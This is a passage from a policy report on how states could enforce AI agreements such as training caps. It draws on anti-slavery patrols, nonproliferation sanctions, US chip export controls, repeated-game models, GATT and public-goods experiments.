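Brazil was the largest remaining market, and Britain eventually used force there. Brazil had banned the slave trade in 1831, to no effect. An 1845 Act of Parliament let the Royal Navy seize Brazilian slave ships and try them in British courts, and by June 1850 British warships were entering Brazilian harbours. On 11 July, Brazil's Council of State decided to give way, and the trade had practically ended by 1853. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) argues that the gunboats only partly explain this outcome. British ships could not police Brazil's coast and plantations indefinitely, so the ban also needed a Brazilian government able to enforce it. After a decade of violent instability in the 1830s, Brazil's government became strong enough to do so only in the late 1840s.

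Kaufmann and Pape nevertheless credit direct British efforts with eventually eliminating about 80 per cent of the trade. This is compatible with the low interception rate because the largest gains came from pressure on the governments of Brazil and, later, Spanish Cuba, which enforced its own ban from 1867. Coercion worked, but the dominant naval power took 43 years to make Brazil comply and 60 to finish suppressing the trade.

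Britain's persistence is also hard to explain by its power. In 1850, 154 members of the House of Commons voted to end the patrols and 232 to keep them. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes Gwee and Tan's study of the votes, which found that members supported the patrols mainly because they opposed slavery on principle. Kaufmann and Pape add that religious Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, often held the balance between the two main parties, so governments could not safely ignore them. An equally strong state with different party politics might have ended the patrols.

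### Sanctions against states seeking nuclear weapons

American policy on nuclear weapons suggests that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, argues that the threat has deterred states from starting nuclear programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made it credible. Sanctions imposed since then have mostly failed to stop programmes that were already under way.

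The reasoning is that the record of sanctions leaves out the states that were deterred. A state that depends heavily on American trade, loans or military aid, and believes it would lose them, never starts a nuclear weapons programme, so the United States never has to sanction it. The states that do start one either have little to lose or have already decided that the bomb is worth the sanctions. Sanctions therefore fall mainly on the states least likely to yield. Low success rates like those Pauly cites cover only the threats that governments had to make, so they probably understate how much a state's power deters others.

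Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller (2014) found statistically that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue the bomb after the US sanctions policy began, and that this effect accounts for much of the decline. Sanctions usually come too late to stop a programme that is already running, but he found that a credible threat of sanctions can do so if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of punishment. Taiwan and South Korea both stopped programmes they had already started, despite facing serious military threats.

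It is hard to know how much of this restraint was due to sanctions. Nobody can observe a programme that a government decided against, and other influences also discouraged nuclear weapons, including American military protection and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Soviet Union also promoted. South Korea and Taiwan would have risked their security as well as their trade by pursuing nuclear weapons.

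The policy failed with Pakistan, partly because the United States wanted Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's programme but would "set that aside for the time being" (quoted by the historian Hal Brands in a review collected in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68*, 2017). A dominant state has interests everywhere, and one of them may at times matter more to it than the rule it is supposed to enforce.

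The United States has also struggled to assure targets that it will keep its promises. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, and the United States left the agreement in 2018. A review published by H-Diplo/ISSF cited the withdrawal as a sign of how tempting it is for presidents to abandon promises made by a predecessor from the other party. Miller (2019) recommended that Washington grant sanctions relief promptly once a target complies, and that it sometimes put nuclear weapons ahead of its other disputes with a country rather than withhold relief until all of them are settled.

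American leverage has also shrunk as targets found other partners. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) points out that a coercer must be strong relative to the target's other potential partners as well as to the target. Iran sold more oil to China in 2022, under US sanctions, than it had in 2017 without them. American companies supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while China and Russia supplied nineteen. In its 2014 nuclear agreement with Vietnam, Washington had to settle for a non-binding statement that Vietnam would not enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors on easier terms.

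### American control over chips

The United States' strongest means of pressure over AI is its control over the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most developers want, and factories in Taiwan make many of them. US export rules apply to American technology even when it is abroad, so they can restrict a sale between two foreign companies. Since October 2022, the United States has used these rules to keep its most advanced chips out of China.

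For most of that time, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent one in a foreign data centre. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, aims to close that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply data centres abroad that provide significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get the licences, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale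 of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

The bureau also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter limits on chips, or a lower standing in the US export system. This is close to coercion as Gilpin described it, and Malaysia or Thailand might well decide that refusing would harm them more than complying. Both resemble Miller's dependent states, because they want American chips and can't yet easily get equivalents elsewhere.

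Smuggling cases give some idea of how much gets through. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting servers worth at least $2.5 billion to China. They allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector, according to Choudhury's *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (2026). In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 Nvidia B300 servers (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). In October, the Department of Justice (2026) announced the arrest of a California business owner on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million.

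These are accusations, and the cases probably show both that enforcement is working and that many chips are getting through. The sums are only a minimum, since they exclude smuggling that hasn't been detected. Some routes may not involve shipping chips into China at all. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Gilpin's worry about multinationals looks prescient here, although the leading state now has to police foreign-owned companies at home as well as its own companies abroad.

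It is uncertain how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers, because no one knows how far their models would trail American ones if they had free access to chips. If the controls were slowing them more each year, the gap should perhaps be growing, but it shrank on the British institute's computer-security tests. However, a chip shortage might not lower the test scores of a country's best model. A developer could put its scarce chips into one strong model and have too few left to serve many customers or run many experiments.

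China is also building up its own chip industry, and American restrictions encourage this by giving Chinese developers a reason to buy from domestic suppliers. Chinese designers can have their chips made at home, where limits on chipmaking machines hold back production, or abroad, which the November rule makes harder. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), manufacturers and packaging firms now have fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's chip falls outside the strictest controls. This may delay the replacement of American chips with Chinese ones by some years. If Chinese chips do replace them, the United States will have less leverage over Malaysia and Brazil as well as China, much as it did in the reactor market once other countries began selling reactors.

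### Washington's hold over American companies

The US government has much more direct power over its own developers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had asked only for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice.

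On 29 September, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

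The commitments are voluntary, but the companies signed them three months after the government showed it could take a leading model off the market. Auditors would also help with detection, since a government can't punish a breach it doesn't know about. This partly answers the worry that a state could sign an AI agreement and then fail to control its own companies. The United States probably could make its frontier companies comply if it wanted to. But it doesn't have the same power over laboratories in China, and it can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

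### An enforcer that is also a competitor

It is hard to tell how much of this leverage serves safety and how much serves American advantage. The November rule's stated aim is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau calls the United States the global leader in the field and says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Johnson connects the rule to growing concern about AI's use in hacking and bioweapon design, so safety is part of the motive. Money has played a part at other times, as in August 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China a weaker chip, the H20, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

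The controls mostly depend on where a developer has its headquarters, regardless of how carefully it works. A Chinese laboratory that tested every model for dangerous abilities would face the same restrictions as one that tested none. This badly weakens chips as a way to enforce an agreement with China. Beijing already faces the restrictions, so threatening to impose them gives it no new reason to keep to a training cap. In the arithmetic above, the chance of punishment after complying is close to 100 per cent.

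Washington could instead offer to relax the controls if China kept to a cap, but Chinese officials would have good reasons to doubt the offer. The United States uses trade restrictions in several other disputes with China, and might keep the chip controls for those. A later president or Congress could also bring them back. And if China opened its data centres to prove compliance, it might reveal how much computing power it had and where it got it, which could lead to tighter controls. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reports that the November rule came as Trump was preparing for talks with Xi Jinping, and that timing would not have reassured Chinese officials either.

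The controls could still limit what China can build, whether or not it agrees to anything. Denial of this kind doesn't depend on the target's trust. But it works only as long as smuggling, renting and Chinese production together provide less than developers need, and it doesn't restrain the country that controls the supply.

Britain had a milder form of this problem with its rivals. Many people in France and the United States saw its patrols as a cover for controlling the seas, even though Britain had given up its own slave trade, at great cost, before asking to search other countries' ships. Today the United States restricts other countries' access to computing power without capping its own developers, so suspicion is easier to understand.

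British judges, opponents in Parliament and rival navies all limited what Britain could do. The checks on Washington look weaker, at least from Beijing's perspective. The Commerce Department issued the November rule without the usual notice and public comment. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional scrutiny, but amid complaints that too many chips were reaching China. Taiwan and other allies could refuse to help enforce the controls, though they depend on American protection. A leading state can also limit its own power so that weaker states will accept its rules, as the political scientist John Ikenberry has argued. For AI, that would mean the United States holding American developers to any limit it wanted to enforce abroad, and the June withdrawals suggest it has the power to do so.

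## Cooperation through repeated dealings, with no one in charge

A state that nobody can pay or force to keep an agreement may still keep it, because it wants the other side's future cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report, two states that meet only once both break the training cap. If they face the same choice every month, with no fixed end, each can make its own restraint depend on the other's. A state that cheats can then lose the other's restraint in later months, even though no authority stands above them.

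### When the future outweighs the temptation

Game theorists label the payoffs with letters. T, the temptation, is what a state gets by cheating alone (5 in the earlier table). R, the reward, is what each state gets when both keep the cap (3), and P, the punishment, is what each gets when both break it (1). The discount factor, d, is the value today of a point that arrives next month. If d is 0.9, a point next month is worth 0.9 today, and a point in two months is worth 0.81. A state may discount the future because it is impatient, or because it thinks the dealings may end before the later payoffs arrive.

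Suppose each state keeps the cap until the other breaks it, and then abandons it for good. A state that always keeps the cap gets R every month, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A state that cheats gets T this month and P in every later month, which adds up to T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the cap is at least as good when

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

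With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the fraction is 2/4, so the cap can hold if each state values next month at least half as much as this one. If each state values next month 0.9 times as much as this one, keeping the cap is worth 30 points in total and cheating is worth 14.

Repeated dealings make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. If each state expects the other to cheat, cheating is still the best reply, and both can keep cheating indefinitely. Cooperation also requires that the states not know when their dealings will end. If both know which month is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in it, so neither has a reason to hold back in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. The political scientist James Fearon objected that a long future can also make an agreement harder to reach, because states bargain harder over terms they expect to live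 with for years.

### The cost of finding out late

So far, the victim has discovered the breach within a month. If discovery takes k months, the cheat collects T for all of them before its payoff drops to P. The same steps then give

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The table compares the total value of cheating with the 30 points from keeping the cap, at a discount factor of 0.9 a month.

| Months before discovery | Cheating, if the prize is 5 a month | Cheating, if the prize is 9 a month |
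|---|---|---|
| **1** | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| **2** | 17.6 | 25.2 |
| **3** | 20.8 | 31.7 |
| **6** | 28.7 | 47.5 |
| **7** | 30.9 | 51.7 |

Raising the prize from 5 to 9 raises the fraction from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts the longest detection lag the agreement can survive from six months to two. With the larger prize, a cheat gains more each month, and the others have less time to catch it.

People rarely seem to abandon an agreement for ever after one breach. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying how communities share forests, fisheries and irrigation water. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she reported that she and her colleagues had not found a single case of resource users responding this way. In the systems that lasted, penalties started very low and rose for repeat offenders.

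Mild retaliation can be enough to deter cheating if the cheating is discovered quickly. When the prize for cheating is 5 points, a state that cheats for one month gains 2 points, then loses 3.4 points over two months of retaliation. But a state that cheats undetected for six months gains 9.4 points, and the other side would have to retaliate for 21 months to cancel that gain. Slow detection therefore pushes states towards long, harsh punishments, which are hard to carry through and very harmful if the accusation was wrong.

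### What institutions add

Two states could in principle manage this arithmetic without an institution. Keohane therefore asked why governments build standing regimes instead of making agreements one at a time. He started from the economist Ronald Coase, who had shown that independent parties could reach an efficient outcome by bargaining if someone enforced a law on who was liable for what, everyone had perfect information, and negotiating cost nothing. States meet none of these conditions, so an arrangement that supplies even part of one is valuable to them.

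Regimes supply little enforceable law, but they make negotiation easier. A single agreement would be enough if governments had only one question to settle about AI, but rules on testing, incident reports and guarding model weights all need a definition of a frontier model. A standing body can settle that definition once for all of them. Keohane expected demand for regimes to grow as the issues in an area became more numerous and more closely linked. Negotiating these issues together also makes trades possible, so a state that loses on one rule can gain on another.

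Information mattered more in his account. A government may refuse a deal that would suit both sides because it suspects the other side knows something it doesn't, as a buyer suspects the seller of a used car. It also has to worry that its partners never meant to comply or won't be able to. Keohane wrote that governments need to "know their partners, not merely know about them". He thought that open governments, even disorganised ones, made better partners than closed ones because outsiders could see how they reached decisions. He also expected cooperation to suffer when an issue became prominent in domestic politics, whatever the leaders intended. Both points suggest that cooperation on AI will be harder, since secretive companies hold much of the relevant knowledge and each government treats the subject as a matter of national strength.

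Linking issues lengthens the tolerable lag. Suppose the two states also have a trade arrangement worth 2 points a month to each, and a state caught breaking the training cap loses it. The tolerable lag then rises from six months to ten if the prize is 5, and from two months to four if it is 9. Keohane similarly argued that deception is a less serious problem the more issues a regime covers and the less each one matters compared with the whole. A state that cheats also damages its reputation with states it might want to deal with later, but only if everyone agrees on what counted as cheating, which is one reason to write rules down.

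Stone and colleagues model this idea by treating an institution as an investment that speeds up the game, so that states spot breaches sooner, settle disputes faster and need less time to organise a response. In the formula above, this means a smaller k.

### Keohane's objections, and what he conceded

Keohane objected that hegemonic stability theory covered only supply: it might explain how easily someone could provide a regime, but it left out how much governments wanted one. He thought the theory failed to explain why regimes changed later than the balance of power did, why some institutions outlasted others in the same field, or why the world had many more regimes in his own day than in the late nineteenth century, when Britain was supposedly dominant.

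His answer to the first puzzle was that a working regime becomes more valuable as officials come to rely on the information it gives them. He borrowed a model of cartels from the economist Oliver Williamson, in which firms can settle at either a high or a low level of cooperation. Firms need much better conditions to move from the low level to the high one than to stay at the high one. If regimes behave like this, a hegemon's decline need not end them.

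In the same model, founding a regime is the difficult part, and here Keohane conceded part of the case for a hegemon. Somebody has to organise the negotiations, and by Olson's reasoning a large state is most likely to find that worthwhile. Stone and colleagues read *After Hegemony* as saying that institutions are the public good a hegemon provides, and that they make cooperation possible afterwards. In the 1982 article, Keohane also accepted that regimes have no coercive resources of their own, so any sanctions have to come from member states. He called the evidence inconclusive on whether hegemony was necessary for cooperation or merely helpful, and said that nobody knew how far institutions could make up for its loss.

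This concession matters a great deal for AI. The postwar trade and monetary regimes already existed when American power began to decline, so Keohane could ask whether they would last. The United States and China have no such regime for AI. His theory offers them good reasons to want one but less help in creating it.

### Trade rules before 1995

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the obvious example of an institution that worked without powers of enforcement. Twenty-three governments signed it in 1947, and it set the rules for much of world trade until the World Trade Organization took over in 1995. As Stone and colleagues point out, it helped simply by making clear what members could expect of each other. A government with a complaint could ask for a panel of experts to rule on it, but the accused government could block the ruling, because adopting it required a consensus.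 The members authorised retaliation only once, in 1952, after American restrictions on dairy imports hurt the Netherlands, and the Dutch never used the permission.

Average tariffs among the main members nevertheless fell from roughly 22 per cent in 1947 to under 5 per cent after the negotiating round that ended in 1994. Trade is unusually well suited to cooperation through repeated dealings. Tariffs are public, and an exporter who has to pay the wrong one will complain within weeks, so cheating is detected quickly. Cheating on one product also gains a country little. The injured country can retaliate with a tariff of about the same value, and both countries expect to trade with each other for decades.

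Realists reply that American power stood behind the agreement. Everyone wanted access to the American market, and the United States sometimes acted as judge and enforcer under domestic laws that let it retaliate against trade practices it considered unfair. Keohane's description of the system gives this reply some support. He saw a tariff deal among the United States, Japan and the European Community as "nested" inside the trade regime, which was nested in arrangements on money, energy and aid that were tied to military relations. A Japanese government tempted to cheat on tariffs therefore had to consider its security guarantee too. Neither the Soviet Union nor the People's Republic of China was a party to the agreement.

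American power is a better explanation for why allies joined GATT than for why the United States, which nobody could force, mostly accepted its rules. It also fits the timing poorly, since members completed two large rounds of negotiations after 1971, when the United States had stopped underwriting the monetary system. But tariffs may make GATT's record look better than it was. Susan Strange, whom Keohane quotes, complained that in the 1970s "soft words" in trade organisations accompanied "hard deeds" by governments, which were finding other ways to keep imports out. GATT is good evidence that rules can hold without a power to enforce them, but much weaker evidence that they can hold without a powerful member that wants them.

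### Promises and fines in the laboratory

There are few historical trade regimes to compare, and nobody can rerun one without the United States. Experimenters, however, can change one rule at a time. The best-known study of this kind, *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992), compares what people do when they can make promises, fine each other, or do both.

Eight players received tokens each round and divided them between a safe investment and a shared pool. The pool paid less per token as more tokens went in, as a fishing ground yields less per boat when it is crowded. The group earned most if it put a total of 36 tokens into the pool, but if the players thought only of themselves, they would put in a total of 64. Left alone, they did even worse than that prediction. The figures below come from Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998) and her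 Nobel lecture, and are for the version in which each player had 25 tokens a round.

| What the players could do | Earnings, as a share of the maximum | Share of promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither talk nor fine each other** | −3% | No promises |
| **Pay a fee to fine someone** | 39%, with the gain wiped out by fees and fines | No promises |
| **Talk before every round** | 62% | 13% |
| **Talk once, then fine each other** | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | Not reported |
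| **Design their own agreement and fines (four groups)** | 93%, or 90% after fines | 4% |
| **Decline the chance to do so (two groups)** | 56% | 42% |

Talk worked surprisingly well even though promises weren't binding. Players who could talk learned only the group's total investment, so they couldn't tell who had cheated. They scolded the unknown culprit anyway ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and this often worked. When each player had 10 tokens, groups that talked earned close to the maximum and broke 19 of 368 promises, or 5 per cent. Groups with 25 tokens per player had more opportunity to cheat and cheated more, as the formula would suggest.

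The 93 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. There were only six groups, and they chose for themselves whether to write an agreement, so those that did may have been more cooperative to begin with. The evidence that talking helps is stronger. In another experiment on shared resources, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, non-binding agreements raised both cooperation and yields, while punishment by other players raised neither.

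The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found punishment alone much more effective. Players in groups of four could keep their money or put it into a common project that paid everyone equally. The group did best if everyone contributed, but each player did best by keeping everything. Without punishment, between 53 and 75 per cent of players contributed nothing in the final round. When players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of their money, and where the same people stayed together throughout, 82.5 per cent contributed everything in the final round. The results may differ because each contribution in this game brings the same return however much others give, which makes the right behaviour easy to see. A shared pool is more complicated, and players who haven't talked may not agree on what to punish.

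People also seem to come to accept sanctions. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 participants, in seven sets of 12, choose each round between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group whose members could do neither. Participants were reluctant at first, but eventually everyone moved to the group with sanctions and cooperated strongly. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven laboratories and found that the group with sanctions had the same advantage in most of them. Another experiment, *Creating an Efficient Culture of Cooperation* (2017), combined free movement between groups with a chance to agree on proper behaviour, and players then needed very little punishment.

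### Adding one strong punisher

In some laboratory experiments, players often welcome something like a dominant enforcer. Diekmann and Przepiorka's *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (2015) gave group members different abilities to punish. Without discussing it, the others left punishment to the strongest member, who punished even at a net loss. In Gross, Méder and colleagues' *Building the Leviathan* (2016), players could transfer their power to punish to one another. Scattered punishment failed to stop free-riding, but groups sustained cooperation when members who kept the rules and disliked punishing gave their power to members who were willing to use it. That enforcer was strong because the other players trusted its motives and gave it their power.

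Giving one player the sole power to punish has limited benefits when information is poor. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, varied how accurately players could see each other's contributions. Overall results were similar under a single punisher and under peer punishment when players had perfect information or almost none. When information was moderately accurate, peer punishment escalated and often hit players who had cooperated, though it also kept cooperation going for longer. A single punisher mostly avoided those mistakes but did not raise cooperation.

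Two other results cast doubt on whether Washington could play this part. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) paired strong players with weak ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who had been cheating was most likely to stop if the partner cooperated. Punishment didn't help, and it sometimes led the cheater to cheat again and retaliate. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, one player decided whether to split $20 with another, while a third could take $5 or $10 from the first. In some versions the third player earned a bonus for punishing, and this profit undermined cooperation. A government that sells chips, competes in AI and punishes other countries' developers has a similar conflict of interest.

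### From students to states

Students playing for a few dollars can't show how a government would behave if it thought its survival was at stake, but some of the findings hold outside universities. Ostrom's Nobel lecture describes experiments with more than 200 villagers in Colombia who depended on local forests and behaved broadly as the students had. In a related study, people in five villages could talk to each other, while people in five others faced an imposed limit on harvesting, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. The villagers under the imposed limit took more from the forest than those who could talk, so an outside enforcer who seldom inspects may be worse than none. Fishers in Brazil who gave more in an experiment also used nets with a wider mesh, which let young fish escape, so the game did measure something about how they lived.

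Villagers and fishers still have to face their neighbours, however, and insults between diplomats rarely have much effect. The experimenter is also a hidden enforcer in every one of these laboratories, making sure that fined players pay, that nobody attacks anyone else, and usually that everyone receives accurate figures. Even the groups that wrote their own agreements could rely on that. States would have to arrange all of it themselves.

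The experiments also test something slightly different from Keohane's theory, which is about selfish states with a long future. The players mostly faced a limited number of rounds, in which selfish people should have cheated, but many cooperated because they disliked breaking promises and were angry at those who did. Governments may share those feelings less, or their citizens may have them. The safest lesson from the experiments is that agreements people already want hold better when those bound by them have discussed the rules and helped choose the penalties.

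### What fast progress does to the arithmetic

Faster AI progress raises T, because a hidden month of extra training is worth more, and lowers d, because each state has less reason to think that today's agreement will still matter in a year. If d drops from 0.9 to 0.8 a month, the tolerable lag falls from six months to three with a prize of 5, and from two months to one with a prize of 9. If d drops below 0.75, a prize of 9 breaks the agreement even when discovery takes only a month.

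American models lead Chinese ones by seven months on average. If American developers stopped at a cap while Chinese developers secretly continued at their usual pace, a six-month detection lag would let China erase most of that lead. If the United States cheated instead, it could nearly double its lead in the same period. Under the first set of payoffs, cooperation can survive a lag of that length, but neither government seems likely to accept the loss.

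Cooperation is even harder to sustain when cheating could win a decisive lead, because the threat of retaliation works only if the victim will still be able to carry it out. Suppose cheating brings some chance of a lead so large that nothing the other side does afterwards matters, and that a cheat who gains it collects 5 points a month for ever. If ordinary cheating is detected within a month, cheating is worth the risk once the chance of such a lead exceeds 44 per cent. If detection takes six months, a 6 per cent chance is enough. Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible, and the closeness of the present race is some reason to doubt it. But even a state that doesn't believe in it may cheat because it thinks its rival does and will cheat first.

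Fear of a shared disaster has the opposite effect, up to a point. In the game of chicken described earlier, where mutual cheating gives each side a payoff of minus 2, the tolerable lag at a prize of 5 rises from six months to eleven. But the threat that supports the agreement is then less believable, because a state whose rival has cheated might prefer to accept the breach, and the rival might count on that.

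Reciprocity is therefore much more likely to sustain some AI promises than others. A state that breaks a promise to report incidents avoids embarrassment and perhaps protects a company, but it doesn't gain a decisive lead, and it will want other countries' warnings next year. The same is probably true of promises to share test methods. A cap on the most powerful training runs is harder to sustain, because a state could gain a lot by breaking it and its dealings with the other states might not last much longer. Linking the cap to trade helps only if the trade benefits at stake are large enough to compare with that gain.

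Keohane argued that states that can't control a danger can instead insure one another against it, as members of the International Energy Agency did in the 1970s by agreeing to share oil in an emergency. For AI, that might mean promising engineers, spare computing capacity or money to a member whose power grid or hospitals an AI system had disabled. This requires less trust than a cap on AI training, and nobody has to inspect a rival's data centres. But insurance works only for harms that hit some members but not all, so it would be little use in the kind of disaster that a training cap is meant to prevent.

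## Enforcement by two powers or a small group

Reciprocity alone probably can't sustain a cap on the most powerful training runs, because the temptation to break it is too strong. Two or three states could enforce the cap instead of a single dominant one, sharing the costs of enforcement, the monitoring and the punishment of violators. Writers on public goods call such a set of states a small group, or "k-group", when its members together gain enough from a public good to supply it without anyone else.

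### What three states can do that one can't

The testing laboratory from the earlier example costs 100 a year and is worth 200 a year to all states together. Suppose that three large states each receive 25 per cent of the benefit and many small states share the rest. Each large state gets 50, so none will pay 100 alone. If two of them split the cost, each pays 50 to get 50. If all three split it, each pays about 33 and comes out about 17 ahead, even though the small states benefit without paying.

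Snidal thought a hegemon's decline could improve matters because of groups like this. He called the possible result "both collectively superior and distributively preferable", meaning the world might get more of the shared good, with the costs and benefits more fairly spread.

When a group needs all three of its members, each has a reason to stay. If one openly stops contributing, the other two can at best break even, so they have no reason to continue, and the one that left loses its 17. With four states at 25 per cent each, any one could leave and the other three would still want to contribute, so each has a reason to leave before the others do.

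Secret underpayment is harder to deter. If the laboratory's value falls in proportion to its budget, a member that withholds its 33 loses only 17 in benefits, so it gains 17 until the others notice. If they notice after a year and stop paying for good, the formula for repeated dealings implies that the arrangement can last if each member values next year at least half as much as this one. A small group therefore needs patience and quick detection like any other group, but fewer governments have to meet these requirements.

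For a training cap, the group must include every state that could exceed it. That rules out most coalitions, but few states could do so. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most frontier AI development.

### How much a leader can ask for

The organiser of any agreement must choose how much to demand of the others, which the laboratory example leaves out. A demanding agreement drives some states away. Stone and colleagues built their model of repeated cooperation partly to show why.

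The model has one leading state and several smaller ones. In each round, the leader names a coalition and a level of effort, a, that every member must make. A member of size w then adds w × a^b to the public good, where b is less than 1, so extra effort brings diminishing returns. The effort reduces each member's payoff by a^c, where c is more than 1, so each extra unit of effort reduces it by more. Every state benefits from the total, Q, whether or not it contributed. Stone and colleagues chose the sizes so that even the leader would lose by contributing alone. The model therefore excludes Olson's privileged group by assumption, and the leader has to organise partners.

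If a member does less than the leader asked, the whole coalition stops work for T rounds. The member saves the cost of its effort, a^c, loses what its own contribution would have given it, w × a^b, and then misses T rounds of net benefit. With a discount factor of d, it contributes if

a^c − w × a^b ≤ (d + d² + … + d^T) × (Q − a^c).

Small states find this condition hardest to meet, because the effort is as great a burden for them as for a large state but adds less to the total. As the leader asks for more, the smallest members drop out first. This is the trade-off between depth (how much each member does) and breadth (how many take part).

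The leader's threat to stop work must also be believable. Instead of stopping, it could expel the shirker and carry on with everyone else. Stopping is better for the leader only if the lost contribution is worth winning back:

w × a^b ≥ (1 − d^T) × (Q − a^c).

A very small state can therefore shirk safely, since nobody will halt a large project on its account.

In one example, the leader has a size of 0.86 and the other five states have sizes of 0.85, 0.75, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.02. To keep all five, the leader can ask for an effort of at most 13.89, and the coalition supplies a total of 23.79. If it drops the smallest state, which has 1 per cent of the others' combined size, it can ask for 14.98 and the total rises to 25.12. The leader's own payoff barely changes, though, and with slightly different sizes it would prefer to keep all five.

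Stone and colleagues therefore ran simulations, drawing 2,000 random sets of states for each of 25 types of world and varying the leader's size. The table gives their averages for the two extremes.

| World | Leader | Effort it demands | Coalition, as a share of the other states' combined size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **18 states, mostly small** | Weaker | 1.80 | 44% |
| **18 states, mostly small** | Stronger | 2.86 | 32% |
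| **10 states, more evenly sized** | Weaker | 5.04 | 62% |
| **10 states, more evenly sized** | Stronger | 7.40 | 54% |

A very strong leader builds a coalition with fewer members and demands more of them than a weaker leader does. But even a weaker leader gets more effort and wider participation in a world of fewer, evenly sized states than a strong leader gets in a world of many small ones.

The result depends on every member having to make the same effort. If the leader could set a separate quota for each country, everyone could take part. Stone and colleagues acknowledge this restriction but think uniform rules are more realistic, because haggling over quotas wastes time. The model also adds contributions together, which suits a laboratory better than a cap, because thirty states that never planned to train a frontier model could join a cap without making anyone much safer.

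Its point about credibility applies more easily to AI. Stone and colleagues compare two American attempts to organise sanctions against the Soviet Union. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington accepted a costly embargo on its own grain exports, and the effort went relatively well. After the crackdown on the Polish trade union Solidarity in 1981, it would not do so again. It threatened European subsidiaries of American firms instead, and backed down when the Europeans defied the threat. A government that asks others to slow their AI developers without slowing its own is in a similar position to Washington in 1981.

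Leaders can also try to exclude outsiders from the good. In the model, exclusion removes the problem of shirking, and the strongest leaders are the most likely to choose it. Stone and colleagues think this explains why the United States preferred separate trade deals with individual countries in the 1930s. They think it opened its arrangements to a wide set of allies after 1945 because the Soviet threat made it too dangerous to treat some allies worse than others. On this account, the Soviet threat explains much of the broad cooperation that hegemonic stability theorists credit to American dominance.

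### Two rivals and the spread of the bomb

The Soviet Union, the United States' rival, helped to run one of the most successful regimes of the period, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty gives its members two different sets of duties. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep theirs, but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire one and accept inspections, and in return they can get help with civilian nuclear power. Ireland had proposed a similar agreement at the United Nations in 1958, but the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text and presented identical drafts in August 1967. The treaty took effect in 1970, and about 190 states belong to it. In 1963, President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do.

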